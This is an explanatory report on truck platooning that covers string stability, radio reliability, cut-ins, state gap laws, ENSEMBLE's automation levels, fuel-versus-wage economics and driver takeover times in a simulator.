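Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues collected over 1,200 miles of driving data from seven car models on sale in 2018 with adaptive cruise control for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). All seven were string unstable, and the researchers confirmed the result for one model with a line of identical cars. McAuliffe, Lammert and colleagues explain in *Influences on Energy Savings of Heavy Trucks Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2018) that a line of vehicles on adaptive cruise control can be less stable than a line of human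 drivers. Without a broadcast from the lead truck, the delays add up from one vehicle to the next.

String stability does not rule out collisions, because it is calculated on the assumption that no vehicle reaches the limit of its brakes. Vegamoor and colleagues simulated six cars travelling one second apart at 108 km/h, each with a randomly chosen maximum braking rate. The gap was long enough for identical cars to be string stable with or without radio. The first car then braked as hard as it could. Over 10,000 runs of each system, radio that never lost a message made collisions less likely and reduced their number in the runs that had any, but did not eliminate them.

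### Lost and false messages

Real radio links lose messages, often several in a row. Vegamoor and colleagues also simulated a link that lost 60% of its messages in bursts, which raised the smallest stable gap from 0.71 to 0.86 seconds. When six vehicles braked sharply, the errors grew along the line at a gap of 0.75 seconds but faded at 0.9 seconds. Even this poor link allowed a shorter gap than the one second needed with sensors alone, as long as the computer tracked how many messages it was losing and widened the gap to match.

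That result describes average behaviour, whereas an emergency stop may depend on a few particular messages. At ENSEMBLE's rate of 20 messages a second, losing three in a row delays braking by 0.15 seconds, or about 3 metres at 80 km/h. If the link fails altogether, the follower is too close to rely on its remaining equipment. A driver cannot be a safeguard until the gap has grown from 11.6 to 41.6 metres. At 5 km/h below the leader's speed, the second truck takes about 22 seconds to drop back that far. The third truck has to drop back 60 metres relative to the leader, so it must slow by twice as much or take twice as long. Braking harder would open the gaps sooner but would disturb the traffic behind more.

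An attacker could cause the same failure by jamming the radio. *Vehicular Platoon Communication* (Taylor, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), a review of such attacks, concludes that a platoon cannot continue under jamming. It also describes false messages, including "ghost" vehicles that do not exist and Sybil attacks, in which one transmitter poses as several vehicles. Missing, delayed or false information can make trucks collide.

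Encryption keys, like those ENSEMBLE's trucks exchange when they join a convoy, make it harder for an outsider to forge a message. A genuine truck with worn tyres can still report the wrong braking rate. Radar can detect a false position, but it cannot detect a wrong braking rate until the truck ahead brakes hard.

### Cars between the trucks

If a car pulls into the middle of a 19-metre gap, it has about 7 metres in front and 7 behind, or 0.3 seconds each way at HelmUK's speed. The car sends no radio messages and can probably stop faster than a truck. At 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 18.5 metres behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² to cover the difference in braking alone. The car therefore puts stronger brakes ahead of weaker ones, the opposite of a sensible order, just when the truck behind has lost most of its gap.

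When a car cuts in, the truck behind it has to drop back, and later uses some fuel to close up again. On a test track, McAuliffe and colleagues found only a marginal effect on fuel use, even when cars cut in and out every two miles. Convoy break-ups in HelmUK had a much larger effect, but they happened at junctions on a busy motorway, often with little time to close up in between.

There is little evidence on safety from real roads. *Assessing The Impacts and Challenges of Truck Platooning on Highway Infrastructure* (Gaweesh, Eghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Florida test in December 2017, in which a pair of platooning trucks drove 1,215 miles. Cars cut in and merged, but the system never initiated hard braking. That is encouraging, but two long-haul trucks cover roughly that distance in a day, and it is far too short to reveal rare events.

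Short gaps discourage cutting in, which protects the platoon but can keep a driver from reaching an exit. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) reviews several simulator studies of this. In one, 40 drivers approached a motorway exit beside three trucks. More of them merged between the trucks when the gaps were longer, and more changed lane late when the gaps were shorter. In another, with 38 drivers, overtaking the whole platoon was easier with 5-metre gaps than with 25-metre gaps, although Olivari and colleagues describe a simulation with the opposite result. Shorter gaps may make overtaking easier partly because they shorten the platoon. Five trucks as long as HelmUK's stretch for about 103 metres with 5-metre gaps and 183 metres with 25-metre gaps. In a third experiment, drivers merged more smoothly and with more time to spare when they could recognise the trucks as a platoon,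 which suggests that markings help.

Away from motorways, pedestrians would have to wait for the whole convoy to pass before crossing. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, 603 people watched virtual-reality videos of automated trucks and said when they would cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, several times longer than the gaps between platooning trucks.

### Whether other drivers follow more closely too

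A platoon could make the traffic around it more dangerous if other drivers copy its short gaps. Several simulator studies have found that people follow the vehicle ahead more closely when driving beside platoons with short gaps.

A more recent study suggests the opposite. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove in a simulator while automated trucks, in groups of two or three, made up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the other traffic. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the trucks' share was 20%, compared with 18.1% when it was 80%.

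The drivers always kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars. As the share of trucks in traffic rose, their average gap grew because they spent more of their following time behind trucks, from 8% at the lowest share to 48% at the highest. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same, so they had not become more careful. Reserving a lane for automated vehicles made no detectable difference.

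This does not refute the earlier studies. Every drive included at least 20% automated trucks, so the experiment could not show whether people would have kept longer gaps with none. The researchers also recruited the drivers, most of them under 30, through a university. A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues cite data from real roads in which drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. If people behave that way outside the simulator, more trucks would mean more close following. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the type of vehicle ahead affects the gap drivers leave than that platoons make other drivers safer.

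### What the law allows

Britain's Highway Code recommends a two-second gap, but American rules vary by state. *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning* (Scribner, 2018), a paper for an advocacy group, sorts the American rules into four kinds: those that require a "reasonable and prudent" distance, a number of seconds, a number of feet, or enough space for another vehicle to enter safely. Truck drivers often must keep a minimum distance in feet, as in these states reviewed by Gaweesh and colleagues.

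| State | Usual minimum for trucks | Equivalent at 80 km/h | Rule for platoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 300 feet (91 m) | 4.1 s | Following trucks exempt if electronics coordinate the brakes |
| Arkansas | 200 feet (61 m) | 2.7 s | Exempt; since 2023 only the lead truck needs a driver |
| Michigan | 500 feet (152 m) | 6.9 s | Exempt, but must give other vehicles safe access to lanes |
| Mississippi | 300 feet (91 m) | 4.1 s | Exempt; two vehicles at most |

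All four minimums are longer than the 41.6 metres that an attentive driver needed in the worked example. Even ENSEMBLE's cautious 33-metre gap would be illegal in these states without an exemption. Utah had a two-second rule instead, and the State of Utah's *Vehicle Platooning Amendments* (2018) exempt connected platoons from it.

Gaweesh and colleagues counted 23 states with platooning laws in February 2025 and found explicit exemptions in all but Florida and North Dakota. Their findings for two states need correction. *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Review & Considerations*, Callon and Carroll's 2024 briefing for Montana's legislature, reports that North Dakota exempted truck platoons in 2019. Gaweesh and colleagues also list Iowa as having no platooning law, but Land Line's *Four states make rule changes to accommodate truck platoons* reports that Iowa lifted its 550-foot minimum gap for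 autonomous trucks.

Other states have been more cautious. Maryland MVA's *Platooning in Maryland* limits platoons to two trucks, each with a driver, and requires them to follow ordinary traffic rules. Montana rejected a platooning bill in 2023, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Platooning* (2025) now requires the state to study whether platooning can be safe there before going further. The study must cover terrain, extreme weather and radio coverage.

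A law can exempt platoons from the usual minimum gap without setting a new one. West Virginia Code's *Platooning*, as it stood in July 2026, allows up to three vehicles to platoon on major highways and requires no driver in the following vehicles. It exempts those vehicles from the rule against following too closely and sets no other gap. An operator files a plan with the state and may start unless the state rejects it within 30 days, so the operator proposes the gap, and officials who want a longer one must object within that time.

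## Choosing what the drivers in the following trucks do

A driver 0.8 seconds behind another truck has too little time to brake in an emergency, so choosing that gap rules out some jobs for the driver. There are four possible arrangements, and the last needs no driver.

| Following driver's role | Who watches the road | Who acts on a failure | What the haulier can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers while the system controls the speed (level 1) | Driver | Driver | Earlier warning of braking; extra fuel savings only at gaps too short for a driver to be a dependable backup |
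| Supervises while the system also steers (level 2) | Driver | Driver | The same, with less effort for the driver |
| Rests or does other work until called (level 3) | System | Driver, on request | Paperwork done on the move; longer trips if the law allows them |
| Not aboard (level 4) | System | System | The driver's wages, and short gaps that do not depend on a person's reactions |

In his foreword to Schirrer and colleagues, Bishop expects the following driver in the first job to respond to other traffic as well as steer, for instance by changing lanes so that someone can merge. A supervising driver has the same duties but less to do.

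Letting drivers rest until called frees their time for other things, but they must stay awake to answer a takeover request, so regulators would have trouble counting those hours as daily rest. Drivers can sleep only if the truck can operate without them. ENSEMBLE's driverless-follower design allows this, since a driver who joins on the motorway becomes a passenger. The haulier still pays that driver, who could then drive the truck from the motorway to the customer.

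### What earlier projects asked of drivers

The early European projects tried to relieve following drivers of steering as well as speed control. CHAUFFEUR linked two trucks with an "electronic tow bar", so that a person drove the first and the second steered, accelerated and braked by itself. KONVOI, a German project of the 2000s, automated the following trucks in much the same way but kept a driver in each to supervise. In SARTRE, a European project that ended in 2012, a trained driver would lead a mixed line of trucks and cars, and the drivers behind could do something else.

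In *Use Case Scenario 1 Freeway Platooning*, Denaro, Arditi and colleagues record how European and American specialists responded to this idea at a symposium. The organisers suggested that truck platoons might appear by 2018 and that regulators might relax the limits on following drivers' working hours. One discussion group questioned whether platooning could be safe below level 4 automation. Another wanted research on how to stop a truck whose driver does not respond when called.

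There was little evidence on the drivers themselves. When Willemsen and colleagues reviewed the earlier projects in 2018, they found that nobody knew how days or months of following would affect a driver's behaviour.

### Why ENSEMBLE dropped its middle level

ENSEMBLE, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and involved all the leading European truck makers, began with three designs arranged in ascending levels. Its *V1 Platooning use-cases, scenario definition and platooning levels* (2018) describes them as follows.

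| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers the following trucks | Driver | System | System |
| Who watches the road | Driver | System | System |
| Who acts on a failure | Driver, if there is time to react | System, "for x seconds" | System |
| Safe outcome after a failure | Driver back in control | Truck stopped in its own lane or the rightmost lane | Truck stopped somewhere safe, such as a fuel station |
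| Smallest gap at 80 km/h | 0.8 s (18 m) | 0.5 s (11 m) | 0.3 s (7 m) |

Level A relied on drivers as the backup at a gap of 0.8 seconds, even though ENSEMBLE accepted that drivers at short gaps cannot be responsible for reacting in time to hard braking. The safety analysis exposed this contradiction and made the project return to gaps of about 1.5 seconds.

Willemsen and colleagues then reorganized the whole scheme around whether the following driver is responsible for driving. A responsible driver needs a gap long enough to react in. If the driver is not responsible, the truck has to handle everything that happens within its operating conditions, including its own faults. Level B fit neither case because it made the system responsible for a number of seconds that the project had not yet specified.

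A level B truck would also have been a poor purchase. To operate safely without the driver for those seconds, it needs sensors that monitor the road, steering and brakes that still work after a fault, and a way to stop safely if the driver never responds. This is much of what a driverless truck needs, but the haulier would still be paying a driver, and most of the financial benefit comes only when the truck no longer needs one.

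Daimler Trucks (2019) used similar reasoning when it decided to go directly from level 2 to level 4 in its own trucks. It saw no customer benefit at level 3 that would justify the cost of the technology.

### ENSEMBLE's two final designs

The supported platoon worked in September 2021, when seven trucks of different makes drove together on a test track and on public roads in and around Barcelona. It also complied with existing European law, but it saved no fuel compared with ordinary driving. ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning*, a brochure of the final results, explains that a 1.5-second gap is not significantly shorter than the gaps trucks already keep.

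CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe* reports that the project's economic analysis found a direct business case for fleet owners only when the following trucks had no drivers, mainly because of lower driver costs. The supported platoon was expected to benefit mostly society, in ways such as safer and smoother traffic. The project also expected the supported platoon to be more comfortable for drivers but did not assess this.

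Nobody had built the version that had a business case. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* explains that automated driving had to advance before the partners could make a version safe enough to test. ENSEMBLE's finding is therefore a forecast about an unbuilt design, which could cost more than the analysts assumed.

In theory, the lead driver handles a "long truck" but is responsible for the safety of the first truck only. The following trucks can brake as hard as their brakes allow, whereas the supported system brakes only moderately. The following trucks must also keep steering and braking after a fault, even if less well than before, because no driver can take over.

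Willemsen and colleagues gave short gaps a low priority in this design. Their simulations allowed gaps as short as 0.3 seconds on dry roads, but the first version would keep to the gaps used by ordinary adaptive cruise control. Because a haulier can save the following driver's wage at any gap, the driverless design can earn money before engineers solve the problem of unequal brakes at very short distances. Any extra fuel saving from shorter gaps can come later.

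The law is a bigger obstacle. According to CORDIS, European rules on following distance, driver alertness, and driving and rest times would have to change. The partners expected to start at night, with at most two driverless trucks behind the lead truck.

### Comparing fuel with wages

A simple formula explains why ENSEMBLE's two designs came out so differently. As a share of what it costs to run the trucks,

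saving = f × e + d × N/(N + 1) − q

where f is fuel's share of the cost, e is the fraction of fuel saved, d is the driver's share of the cost, N is the number of following trucks without a driver, and q is the extra cost of the equipment. One person still drives the first truck, so a convoy of N + 1 trucks saves N wages. In a supported platoon N is zero and the wage term disappears.

If fuel makes up 25% of the total cost and drivers 40%, saving 4% of the fuel cuts the total by 1%, while removing four out of five drivers cuts it by 32%. Neither figure includes the cost of equipment.

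Current figures are similar. ATRI (2026), the research institute of the American trucking industry, puts the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, or $1.854 without fuel, which makes fuel 20.6% of the total. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) reports ATRI's figures for drivers, 81.8 cents a mile in wages and 21.0 cents in benefits, or 44.0% of the total. For French long-distance haulage, CNR's *Pondérations retenues dans les indices synthétiques TRM* (2026) attributes 20.9% of costs to diesel, 29.5% to the driver and 6.7% to the driver's travel expenses.

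The 4% fuel saving is an estimate from *Two-Truck Platooning*, a 2016 study by the North American freight-efficiency group NACFE. It is the average for the two trucks after allowing for traffic, terrain and time spent apart.

| Share of total cost saved, before equipment | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| 4% less fuel, every driver aboard | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One driver for two trucks | 22.0% | 18.1% |
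| One driver for three trucks | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| One driver for five trucks | 35.2% | 29.0% |

The wage rows exclude fuel savings. Most of the wage saving comes from the first driverless truck, and each further truck adds less. At the 0.5% fuel saving that HelmUK measured, the figure in the first row would fall to 0.1%.

A saving of 0.8% matters to hauliers because their margins are thin. ATRI puts operating margins for general truckload carriers below 1%, so a carrier that could keep the whole saving might nearly double its profit. That helps explain why platooning attracted interest for so long. But the cost of equipment can easily cancel the saving, which comes to 1.9 cents a mile, or about $1,660 a year for a truck that covers the 85,991 miles given in ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Hauliers spend 28.3 cents a mile on buying or leasing the truck, so a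 7% rise in that cost would offset the fuel saving.

Driverless trucks leave far more room for expensive equipment. If automation doubled the purchase cost of each following truck, a convoy of three would still save about 21%. (The doubling is only an illustration, and it leaves out the cost of depots and support staff.)

The wage figures are upper limits, though, because they assume that the following trucks never need a driver. CNR estimates that a full-time long-distance driver in France spends 73.8% of working time driving and the rest on jobs such as loading and waiting. If the haulier still had to pay for the time not spent driving, the French saving for three trucks would drop from 24.1% to 17.8%. If the trucks also drove only 65% of their distance in a convoy, as NREL estimated for the United States, the saving would drop to about 11.6%, which is still roughly 14 times the fuel saving.

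Fuel prices would have to rise enormously to change the ranking. In France, LCLDF (2026), a trade body for refrigerated transport, reported that diesel rose by €0.40 a litre between January and April 2026. At CNR's December 2025 prices, that increase would lift fuel to about 26% of total costs, and a 4% fuel saving would then cut total costs by just over 1%.

Letting a following driver rest falls between these two cases. The haulier still pays the driver, but the truck might travel more miles if the law stopped counting time spent following as driving time. American hauliers spend 40.4 cents a mile on buying or leasing trucks and trailers. If each truck covered 20% more miles a year, that cost per mile would fall by at most a sixth, or 2.9% of the total cost per mile. The saving would be smaller if the extra miles wore the truck out sooner. Drivers paid by the day would also cost less per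 mile, unlike those paid by the mile.

Earlier Dutch studies disagreed about whether fuel savings alone could justify the investment. U.S. DOT's *Truck Platooning Business Case Study finds fuel savings alone offset annual costs* (2017) summarises an analysis of three Dutch logistics firms by the research organisation TNO, in which labour savings were pure profit. TNO (2017) then valued platooning along a whole freight corridor at about €305 million for 2020 to 2035. Most of this value depended on highly automated platoons arriving near 2030. Without labour savings, the corridor still showed a positive result in 2030, from fewer accidents and almost €7.5 million a year in fuel savings. That result includes benefits to society, which do not help a haulier pay for the equipment.

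### Daimler and Peloton

Truck makers and investors judged platooning for themselves before ENSEMBLE had finished. In January 2019 Daimler Trucks announced that it saw no business case for platooning in American long-distance haulage, where it had expected the largest benefits. In several years of tests, platooning had saved less fuel than Daimler hoped, even in perfect conditions, and the trucks lost part of the saving when they closed up after each separation, as they did in HelmUK. SAE International (2019) adds that platoons were difficult to form and keep together.

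Daimler's conclusion applied to new, highly aerodynamic trucks. These trucks burn less fuel to begin with, so each percentage point saved is worth less money. This helps reconcile Daimler's conclusion with Transport Canada's earlier finding that streamlined trailers slightly increased the percentage of fuel that platooning saves. Daimler stayed in the joint projects it had already started, including ENSEMBLE, while committing €500 million to level 4 trucks that drive without a leader.

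Peloton Technology, a Silicon Valley start-up, had more at stake because platooning was its whole business. Its first product, PlatoonPro, was a level 1 system with a driver in each truck. In July 2019 the company announced a second product, "Automated Following", in which the rear truck had no driver. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Peloton Announces Level 4 Driverless Truck Platooning System* (2019) presents it as an answer to the doubts of Daimler's truck chief, Martin Daum. Peloton had first promised fuel savings of a few per cent, but now promised twice as much freight per driver, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Peloton Develops a Level 4 Automated Platooning System* (2019).

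Peloton's founder, Josh Switkes, also thought a following truck would be easier to engineer than a truck driving alone. He told IEEE Spectrum that a following truck does not have to account for what is far ahead, but has to avoid hitting the truck in front and detect vehicles trying to get in between. The task is simpler, but only while there is a truck to follow.

Bishop wrote in February 2021 that supported platooning "is now poised for commercial launch". Peloton ceased operations that year, as SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022) reports. Start-ups fail for many reasons, so Peloton's closure does not prove that a driverless follower was a bad idea, and Chinese companies have since taken up 1+N convoys. But both Daimler and Peloton had already moved away from selling systems that let trucks follow closely with a driver in every cab.

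### Reasons to keep a driver in every truck

Hauliers' accounts omit some of the benefits of a supported platoon. Many trucks already follow one another closely with no radio link, some of them illegally close. ENSEMBLE estimated that at least 15% of trucks drive near enough to another truck to benefit from its system without changing their behaviour. Warning drivers earlier of hard braking, without changing the gap, is probably the safety improvement from platooning that costs the least money and takes the least control away from drivers.

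Road experience with such systems is encouraging but limited. TNO (2023) ran two trucks with cooperative adaptive cruise control on public roads between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam in the summer of 2022. The trucks had no near misses in 20 test days, but that is far too short a trial to measure an effect on serious accidents.

The benefit also depends on other hauliers buying the equipment, since both trucks need a compatible radio. If a fifth of all trucks had one, spread at random, both trucks would have one in only 1 pair out of 25. The first hauliers to buy would therefore get very little warning for their money. A regulator who wanted the safety benefit would probably have to require or subsidise the equipment, as with other devices that mainly protect people outside the buyer's own fleet.

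Keeping drivers aboard also makes it much less troublesome when a convoy splits. In a supported platoon, each driver can carry on to the destination, whereas a driverless follower may have to wait on the hard shoulder, or in a live lane, until someone collects it. A person in the cab can also notice a shifting load or decide not to try a flooded road, even if no engineer foresaw the situation. The lead driver in a 1+N convoy can do some of this, but may be 100 metres from the problem and has to look after all the trucks.

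This argument is strongest for problems that allow minutes to think, and much weaker for emergencies that leave a second or two. In Calvert and colleagues' imaginary convoy at the lane closure, an attentive following driver could do nothing. ENSEMBLE saw a safety advantage in the driverless design because the following trucks' safety would no longer depend on their drivers' behaviour. Daimler made a similar point about sensors, which never tire. If a designer keeps drivers for their judgement, the gap and the warnings have to leave them time to use it.

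In the recent American freight market, a driverless following truck is more likely to replace a working driver than to fill an empty seat. Driver wages rose by 2.5% in 2025, slightly less than inflation, and hauliers left about 10% of their trucks without a driver while freight was scarce. ATRI reports that employment in long-distance trucking was still below its 2024 level in the first half of 2026, and well below its level before the pandemic. These figures do not look much like the driver shortage that supporters of driverless followers often cite. Bishop calls that shortage the main long-term motive worldwide, and ENSEMBLE expected its night-time convoys to ease it in Europe.

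By ATRI's averages, the driver of one truck costs about $88,000 a year in wages and benefits. Saving fuel reduces the diesel burned, but much of the wage saving is income transferred from drivers to hauliers and their customers. Society gains from the wage saving to the extent that the drivers find other useful work. A haulier comparing the two designs can ignore whether they do, but a government deciding whether to change its rules on alert drivers and rest times has reason to consider it.

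## Deciding when a driver must take over, and how long that takes

A driver who does paperwork in a following truck can act as a backup only if the truck alerts them early enough. Even a driver who constantly watches the road needs a moment to start steering after suspecting a problem. The time available depends on the kind of problem, because a system can predict some problems minutes ahead and never detects others.

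### Events that call for a driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rule for level 3 driving on motorways, distinguishes between planned events, unplanned events and failures. Planned events are known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the trip leaves the motorway. Designers expect unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck, to happen at some point, but the system cannot predict when. Failures include a broken sensor and a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

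A system can also misread the road, for instance by missing a row of cones. It then issues no takeover request, because it has detected nothing wrong. The driver may also step in because they doubt that the system will cope.

| Reason for taking over | Example | Warning the system can give |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end of the operating conditions | Motorway exit | Minutes |
| Unplanned end of the operating conditions | Roadworks, heavy rain | From the moment of detection, often only seconds |
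| Fault | Broken sensor | None beforehand |
| Misread situation | Undetected cones | None |
| Driver's own doubt | Closing too fast on the vehicle ahead | None |

Better warnings help drivers take over for exits, roadworks and some faults, but a system can't warn about cones it never detected. Only a driver who is watching can catch that kind of error, so a design that lets drivers look away has to make such errors very rare.

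Drivers who are supposed to monitor the system often step in unprompted. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 systems on real roads. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. Drivers seem to step in when the system brakes later than they would. That cue would probably come too late for a truck driver 18 metres behind a trailer.

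### Truck drivers in a simulator

Most takeover experiments have used car drivers. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) reports one with 22 experienced truck drivers in a truck cab mounted on a moving simulator. Each driver sat in the second truck of a two-truck platoon, following 0.8 seconds behind the first at 80 km/h, while the system controlled steering and speed.

The researchers compared three ways of spending the time. In one trial the drivers watched the road with their hands and feet off the controls, in another they used a hand-held tablet, and in a third they rested with their eyes closed. After four minutes of watching, or eight minutes of the other activities, a text message and a sound prompted them to take over. They pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready and did not have to hurry.

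Drivers took an average of 4.45 seconds to take over. The fastest takeover lasted 1.75 seconds and the slowest 11.31, and 95% were complete within 8.5 seconds. Drivers who had been watching the road needed about 2 to 3 seconds, while those who had been using a tablet or resting needed more than 5.

Zhang's team also used video to measure how long drivers took to start moving their hands and how long the movement itself took. Drivers with a tablet started moving about as soon as drivers who were watching, but then spent an average of 4.61 seconds putting the tablet down and reaching the button, compared with 1.67 seconds for drivers with free hands. Drivers with closed eyes took longer to start (1.89 seconds) and needed another 3.53 seconds to finish. In six of those trials, the driver had leaned back and first had to adjust the seat. One driver seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused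 for the first few seconds.

Much of the delay was therefore physical, so it is easier to reduce than a delay caused by slow thinking. Zhang cites earlier studies of car drivers in which holding a device added about 1 to 2 seconds to takeover times compared with using one hands-free. A haulier who wants following drivers to do paperwork could mount the screen on the dashboard and limit how far the seat reclines.

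For the first 10 seconds after drivers pressed the button, the trucks wandered more within their lane and their speed varied more. Both settled within 20 seconds. Calvert and colleagues therefore argue that a driver can formally have control for 10 seconds or more before being fully engaged in driving. Zhang's drivers also kept dropping back for about a minute and a half, until they reached their preferred gap of 2.7 seconds behind the leader, more than three times the platoon's gap.

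The researchers then ran two extra, harder trials, in which the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, starting three seconds after the driver had taken over. Every driver braked in time, after 1.07 seconds on average, and using a tablet beforehand made no significant difference. In a separate trial, the system failed without warning and the drivers had to avoid a stationary truck. They all did, but the researchers had not allowed them to do anything else while the system drove.

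These results are encouraging for planned handovers, such as leaving a platoon before an exit, but are a weaker guide to emergencies. The drivers had practised, had been away from the task for eight minutes at most, and chose their own moment to take over. Real drivers could be slower after hours of monotony.

### Planning for the slow drivers

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis in which Zhang and four other researchers combined the results of 129 takeover studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the study and conditions, and averaged 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars.

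The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design because a slow driver can take many times as long, while nobody can be more than a second or two faster. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang cites, car drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

Researchers disagree about how much a driver's other activities affect takeovers. In *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, Gold (2016) analysed 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. Traffic density, the time available, practice and age had large effects, while the load from another task had a rather small one. In *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Radlmayr (2020) likewise found in two further experiments that the traffic situation strongly affected how well people took over, while changes in the driver's state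 had little effect.

Zhang's tablet users, by contrast, took about twice as long as the drivers who were watching. Urgency probably explains part of the difference, since Gold's drivers had limited time to respond, whereas Zhang's could take their time putting the tablet away. Both Gold and Radlmayr found large differences between individual drivers, and this finding matters most for a designer.

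If a designer allowed 8.5 seconds, the time within which 95% of Zhang's takeovers were complete, one driver in 20 would still be late. A late takeover is more likely in a platoon, because every following driver has to take over in time. If each has a 5% chance of being late, independently of the others, at least one of two following drivers will be late in about 10% of handovers, and at least one of four in about 19%. To reduce the figure for four drivers to 5%, the designer would have to allow enough time for all but the slowest 1.3% of takeovers, and an experiment with 22 people is too small to show how long that is.

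Takeover times measured in the laboratory may also be shorter than those on the road. In a Delft experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. Someone who expects a request within a minute is unlikely to be surprised by it, and Gold found that people improve with repetition. A professional driver, by contrast, might receive one unexpected request a month.

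### How much time to allow

A driver needs time to respond and then more time to deal with whatever caused the request. Liang and colleagues express this as a simple sum:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In a comparison of experiments in which researchers had recommended a time budget, drivers on average took 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds after that. Responding took less than a third of the time the researchers thought drivers needed.

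Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. In 2013, one team found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them.

A fast response can also mean that the deadline was too tight. In a 2024 experiment, drivers responded after 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds to take over, and after 3.47 seconds when they had 11. The researchers nevertheless recommended giving drivers 15 seconds. Drivers who have more time tend to use some of it, and they generally drive better afterwards.

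An earlier warning does not always help. If a request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic, for instance by allowing longer for someone whose hands are full. This requires the vehicle to predict takeover time accurately and to know about the problem early enough to give the extra time. It can do both fairly easily for a planned exit. For a fallen load, it can give only as much time as the detection distance of its sensors allows, even if the driver needs more.

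At 80 km/h, even modest delays use up a lot of road.

| Time | Distance at 80 km/h | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 56 m | Typical truck driver who was already watching |
| 5 s | 111 m | Slightly less than a typical driver who was resting or using a tablet |
| 8.5 s | 189 m | 95% of Zhang's takeovers complete |
| 10 s | 222 m | Unsteady driving after a takeover |
| 20 s | 444 m | Time for steering and speed to settle after a takeover |
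| 25.7 s | 571 m | Slowest car driver without time pressure |

A truck driver who takes 5 seconds to respond and drives unsteadily for another 10 covers 333 metres before driving steadily again. If the truck has to stop, braking at 5 m/s² adds about 49 metres to the distance covered before the driver responds.

A following truck can rarely detect a hazard that far ahead on its own, so the warning has to come from the lead truck, a map or a roadside transmitter. The radio link that lets the trucks drive close together therefore also makes an early takeover request possible, if the system uses it for that.

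### The work zone, second by second

In Calvert and colleagues' hypothetical convoy, the second truck was travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) when the lead driver swerved around the lane closure. The second driver received the takeover request 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres, before the work zone. Even the fastest of Zhang's drivers needed more than 1.5 seconds just to press a button.

Braking would not have stopped the truck before the work zone either. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop from that speed. It would still have entered the work zone at 36 km/h if the brakes had come on at the instant of the request, and at 62 km/h if the driver had taken one second to start braking.

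A longer gap would have given the driver some more time, about one second before the cones for each second added to the gap. But to give the driver 8.5 seconds, the gap would have had to grow by 7 seconds, or 140 metres, and the trucks would hardly have been a platoon. A louder alarm would have made no difference. Keeping the following drivers' hands on the wheel would have removed the handover, a real gain, but they would still have had to copy a sharp swerve in a heavy truck within 1.5 seconds.

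Deciding earlier that the drivers must take over is the change most likely to have prevented the crash. A system that treated any lane closure as the end of its operating conditions could have alerted all three drivers 20 seconds ahead, or 400 metres at this speed. They could then have opened the gaps and changed lane normally.

This needs no exceptional sensors, because all three drivers had already seen the roadworks. But the following drivers could not choose whether to trust the system, and the lead driver was waiting for an automatic lane change, even though Calvert and colleagues describe that driver as steering the lead truck. A clear display of who is steering and a standing instruction to break up the convoy before lane closures would have dealt with both problems.

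Breaking up early costs fuel, as it did at HelmUK's junctions, but a supported platoon has little saving to lose.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 gives the driver of a level 3 car far more time than the driver in the work zone had. It applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h when it came into force in January 2021 and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. Above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop.

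For a planned event, the system must issue the takeover request early enough that the car could stop before reaching the event, even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event or a failure, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car then keeps driving while the request is pending.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switches off films or other entertainment on its own screens |
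| Within 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if there was none |
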